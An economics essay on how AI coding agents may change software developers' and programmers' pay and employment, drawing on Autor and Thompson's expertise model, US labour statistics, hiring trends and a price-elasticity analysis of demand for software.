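The model has two main assumptions. Workers can do any task at or below their level of expertise, but none above it. And everyone who holds a job must be able to do all of its tasks that machines haven't taken over. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, people with less training can enter the job. Each worker produces more, but the extra competition pulls pay down. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones. Their pay rises, and fewer people qualify for the job. A lecture slide from MIT (2026) shows these opposite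 results for two jobs that each lose 25% of their tasks.

Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 US occupations. They rated a task as more expert if its official description used rare words that belong to a particular field. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. Occupations that lost tasks also tended to shrink, whatever happened to the expertise they required.

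They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason, which is that once each clerk could do more, fewer were enough to meet demand. The evidence also comes from software that followed explicit rules, which couldn't do tasks that people do well but can't explain. These were often the expert tasks that kept their value. Language models learn many of them from examples, so the next forty years may not repeat the pattern.

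### Two developers

Two hypothetical developers, Ana and Ben, each spend 100 hours on a typical project, 60 of them writing code. If agents cut the coding to 10 hours, each project takes 50 hours.

Ana writes code at a company whose senior staff write detailed specifications. She also goes to meetings, runs tests and reports progress. Coding is the only part of her job that takes a scarce skill. If AI takes over the coding, many more people will be able to do the rest, so her pay will probably drift down towards what those people earn elsewhere, though there may be more jobs like hers.

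Ben builds systems that plan nurses' shifts. He finds coding easy, and his scarce skill is working out what the wards need and how to divide the system into parts. He charges $5,000 for a project that takes 100 hours, so he earns $50 an hour. Agents cut the work to 50 hours, which raises his pay to $100 an hour if his price holds and $70 if competition pushes it down to $3,500. He earns less per hour than before only if the price falls below $2,500. A graduate who could once have joined him as a coder now has little to offer, so fewer people can enter his line of work.

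In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson argue that AI's effect on engineers' pay depends on which tasks it takes over. For senior engineers, these are mostly inexpert tasks such as routine debugging, so their pay will probably rise. For junior engineers, AI takes over the basic programming that was their main contribution. Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall, while employment may rise as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field.

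Ben's advantage lasts only while the skill of specifying problems is scarce. Models might learn to specify problems, just as they are already learning to ask good questions. Pay can also change direction when automation reaches a different part of a job. Autor and Thompson describe how software first took over the thinking in Amazon's warehouse jobs and robots are now taking over the physical work, which could make the remaining jobs more technical and better paid. Developers' pay could move in the opposite order, rising while agents take over the coding and falling if they then take over the specifying.

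Ben's customers could also learn to do his work. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people in other occupations succeeded almost as often as software workers, so a ward manager with an agent might plan her own shifts. Developers might then not benefit even if specifying is the valuable skill.

Hilton (2026), in *From Stonemasons to Carpenters*, compares developers to bridge builders. Stonemasons once built bridges stone by stone, but Hilton's grandfather was a carpenter who made the wooden moulds for concrete ones. Hilton finds the change exciting and thinks developers should now build the moulds, meaning tests, documentation and other constraints on the code that agents generate. The comparison is less comforting for stonemasons, because Autor and Thompson observe that when new expertise becomes valuable, it usually benefits different people from those whose expertise has lost its value.

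### Programmers and software developers

If specifying is scarcer than coding, software developers should have done better than computer programmers since language models arrived. US statistics allow a rough test, because they count the two occupations separately. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*, a profile in an official database of occupations, describes programmers as working "from specifications drawn up by" developers or other people. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers analyse users' needs, design each piece of a system and plan how the pieces will work together, and writing code "is not their primary responsibility". MyFuture, a careers site, also lists developing specifications among developers' duties.

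| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in May 2025 | 92,230 | 1,687,890 |
| Change in jobs, 2023 to 2025 | −27.5% | −0.3% |
| Median pay, 2023 | $99,700 | $132,270 |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| Projected change in jobs, 2024 to 2034 | −6% | +16% |

The job counts come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) survey of employers. Vice reported the changes from 2023 to 2025, and the earlier pay figures come from a summary on Slashdot.

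Developers have clearly done better than programmers on jobs, but only slightly better on pay. Developers' median pay rose by 2.8% over two years and programmers' by 0.7%, while the median for all US occupations rose by 3% in the second year alone. So by May 2025 developers had gained no visible pay premium for being able to specify problems, though much of the growth in coding agents came later.

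The number of programmers fell sharply while their pay barely moved, which doesn't match either kind of clerk. It looks more like the separate effect that Autor and Thompson found, in which an occupation shrinks because it loses tasks. That makes sense if AI is taking over most of the job and not just its easiest or hardest part.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The decline began long before language models. Fortune (2025) reports that the US had more than 300,000 programmers in 1980, more than 700,000 in the early 2000s, and about half as many by 2025. Some programmers only changed category. The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?* points out that the statistics once put everyone in computing into three broad groups, but by 2000 had about a dozen, including web developers and several kinds of administrator. An employer can also reclassify a programmer as a developer by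 changing the job title. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* says that the two occupations' duties overlap in some businesses.

Fortune's figures, which come from a household survey, imply at least three times as many programmers in 2025 as employers reported. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, and it is slow to show sudden changes because it combines three years of responses. Median pay can mislead too. If companies stop hiring beginners, fewer low-paid programmers are counted, so the median rises even if nobody gets a raise.

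The Bureau of Labor Statistics is cautious in projecting how AI will affect jobs. It expects the number of programmers to decline because companies will automate repetitive programming tasks and because some of the more skilled tasks will move to other workers, such as developers. It still expects the number of developers to grow much faster than average, but by less than it previously projected. The bureau (2025) projected growth of 17.9% for 2023 to 2033. Its latest projection, for 2025 to 2035, is 10%, compared with 3.5% for all occupations.

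These figures are weak evidence that developers' jobs are safe, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace. The bureau warns in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster.

### Fewer beginners, few dismissals

Young developers have fared worst. Lucas's blog post *Programmer employment fell 27.5% in two years* cites a finding from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its 2022 peak. Over roughly the same period, the official count of all developers rose slightly, from 1,692,100 in 2023 to 1,717,800 in 2025, so the number of older developers must have held steady or grown.

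This is what one would expect if specifying is the scarce skill and people learn it on the job. It fits less well with Autor and Thompson's suggestion that automating basic programming could bring more people into entry-level work. That could still happen if employers start hiring people who know a field well but can't code, though these hires would often appear in the statistics as accountants or nurses.

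Companies seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring less. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found the effect of AI works through "slower hiring rather than increased separations". Dismissing people is expensive, and the company loses their knowledge of its systems, which helps staff use agents well. A company that stops recruiting graduates avoids both problems.

Records of layoffs fit this account. US law requires companies to give notice of large layoffs, and in March 2025 New York became the first state to add a box to the form for layoffs caused by AI. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 one company had, the coffee maker Nespresso, in a notice covering 46 of the roughly 25,000 people laid off in the state over the period. These notices are good evidence against mass layoffs because of AI, at least in New York and if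 companies filled in the form honestly. They don't cover hiring, since a company doesn't have to file anything when it leaves a job unfilled.

Several companies outside New York's records blamed AI for job cuts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this was mostly an excuse. Block, the company behind Cash App, cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. Snap also blamed AI for job cuts while an activist investor was demanding savings. In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than saying they are short of money.

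Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, of more than 1,000 executives, in which only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they were already using, while 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI. They treat the gap as a sign of how misleading the stories about AI are. But executives who cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work are still cutting them because of AI, even if they turn out to be wrong.

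Economists also disagree about why programming jobs have declined. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the jump in programmers' unemployment "really does look at least partly like" an early effect of AI. Others point to high interest rates and to the technology industry's contraction after the pandemic. The timing can't show which explanation is right, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the year US interest rates rose steeply. Young people also tend to lose out in any slowdown, since employers find it easier not to hire than to dismiss staff.

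A better test would compare similar companies that adopted agents at different times and check whether each one hired fewer beginners afterward. Interest rates rose for all of them at once, so higher rates couldn't explain declines that began at different times.

If companies stop training beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced developers, because they can't all hire people who gained experience elsewhere. Autor and Thompson expect that other ways of training beginners will appear, as medical residencies and flight simulators did. Until then, each company has a reason to let others pay for the training.

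### When cheaper software means more work

If agents halve the work in each project, total work still grows if customers buy more than twice as many projects. Economists measure how buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. For a large change, a simple version is

(projects after) / (projects before) = (old price / new price)^ε.

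Suppose the price of software is proportional to the hours it takes. If the hours per project fall from h₀ to h₁, the number of projects is multiplied by (h₀/h₁)^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, taken as a positive number. Total hours are therefore multiplied by (h₀/h₁)^(ε − 1), so they grow if ε is above 1, stay the same if it equals 1, and shrink if it is below 1.

Suppose there are 100 projects like Ana's and Ben's, each with 60 hours of coding and 40 hours of specifying and other work. Agents cut the coding to 10 hours, and the price halves.

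| Elasticity | Projects | Total hours | Specifying and other work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 7,100 | 5,700 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 200 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 14,100 | 11,300 | 2,800 |

The work of specifying grows in every case, even at an elasticity of 0.5, when total work falls, because each project still needs 40 hours of it and the number of projects rises. Coding by people falls in every case, and would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.6. Demand for specifiers could therefore grow while coders lose their jobs and the total number of developers shrinks.

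The result for specifiers changes if agents also speed up their work. If specifying and the rest fall from 40 hours to 20, a project takes 30 hours in all. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 183 projects, which need about 3,700 hours of this work instead of 4,000. Those hours now grow only if the elasticity is above about 0.58. Even then, the extra hours might go to customers who write their own specifications.

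Prices may also fall by less than hours do, because companies have to pay for the models and may keep some of the savings as profit. In that case customers buy fewer extra projects than the formula implies. As long as the other 40 hours remain, faster coding alone can't cut the price by more than 60%.

Bessen (2026) argues in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that demand for software has so far been elastic enough to keep the number of developers growing. He counts 2.5 million US developers in February 2026, a record, and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. His total is much larger and grows much faster than the official figures given earlier, so the increase depends partly on who counts as a developer. By his estimate, output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6% a year from 2022 to 2025, while software output grew by about 9.3% a year. If software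 output grows by 9.3% a year and output per developer by 6%, the number of developers has to rise by about 3% a year.

Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive. The data also don't measure elasticity directly, because people bought more software for other reasons too, such as new products. In Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on mobile apps, developers wrote far more code but people used apps no more than before, which suggests that demand for some kinds of software is already close to its limit. Business software may have more room to grow.

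Elastic demand can become inelastic. Bessen (2018) found this pattern in textiles, steel and cars, where jobs grew for decades alongside rapid automation and then declined. In the 19th century, cheaper cloth attracted so many new buyers that textile employment rose even as machines did most of the work. By the mid-20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased cloth sales much.

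Software could reach that point sooner if its price falls faster. Bessen doubts that developers will lose their jobs to AI soon, partly because productivity gains of about 50% are much smaller than the 150% that developers achieved between 2003 and 2025. But Kwa's best guess is that by mid-2026 AI had also raised researchers' output at Anthropic by 150%, to 2.5 times its 2024 level. Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic. If others catch up within a few years, customers will have to buy about 2.5 times as much software to keep the same number of developers employed. At 9.3% a year, that growth would take about ten years.
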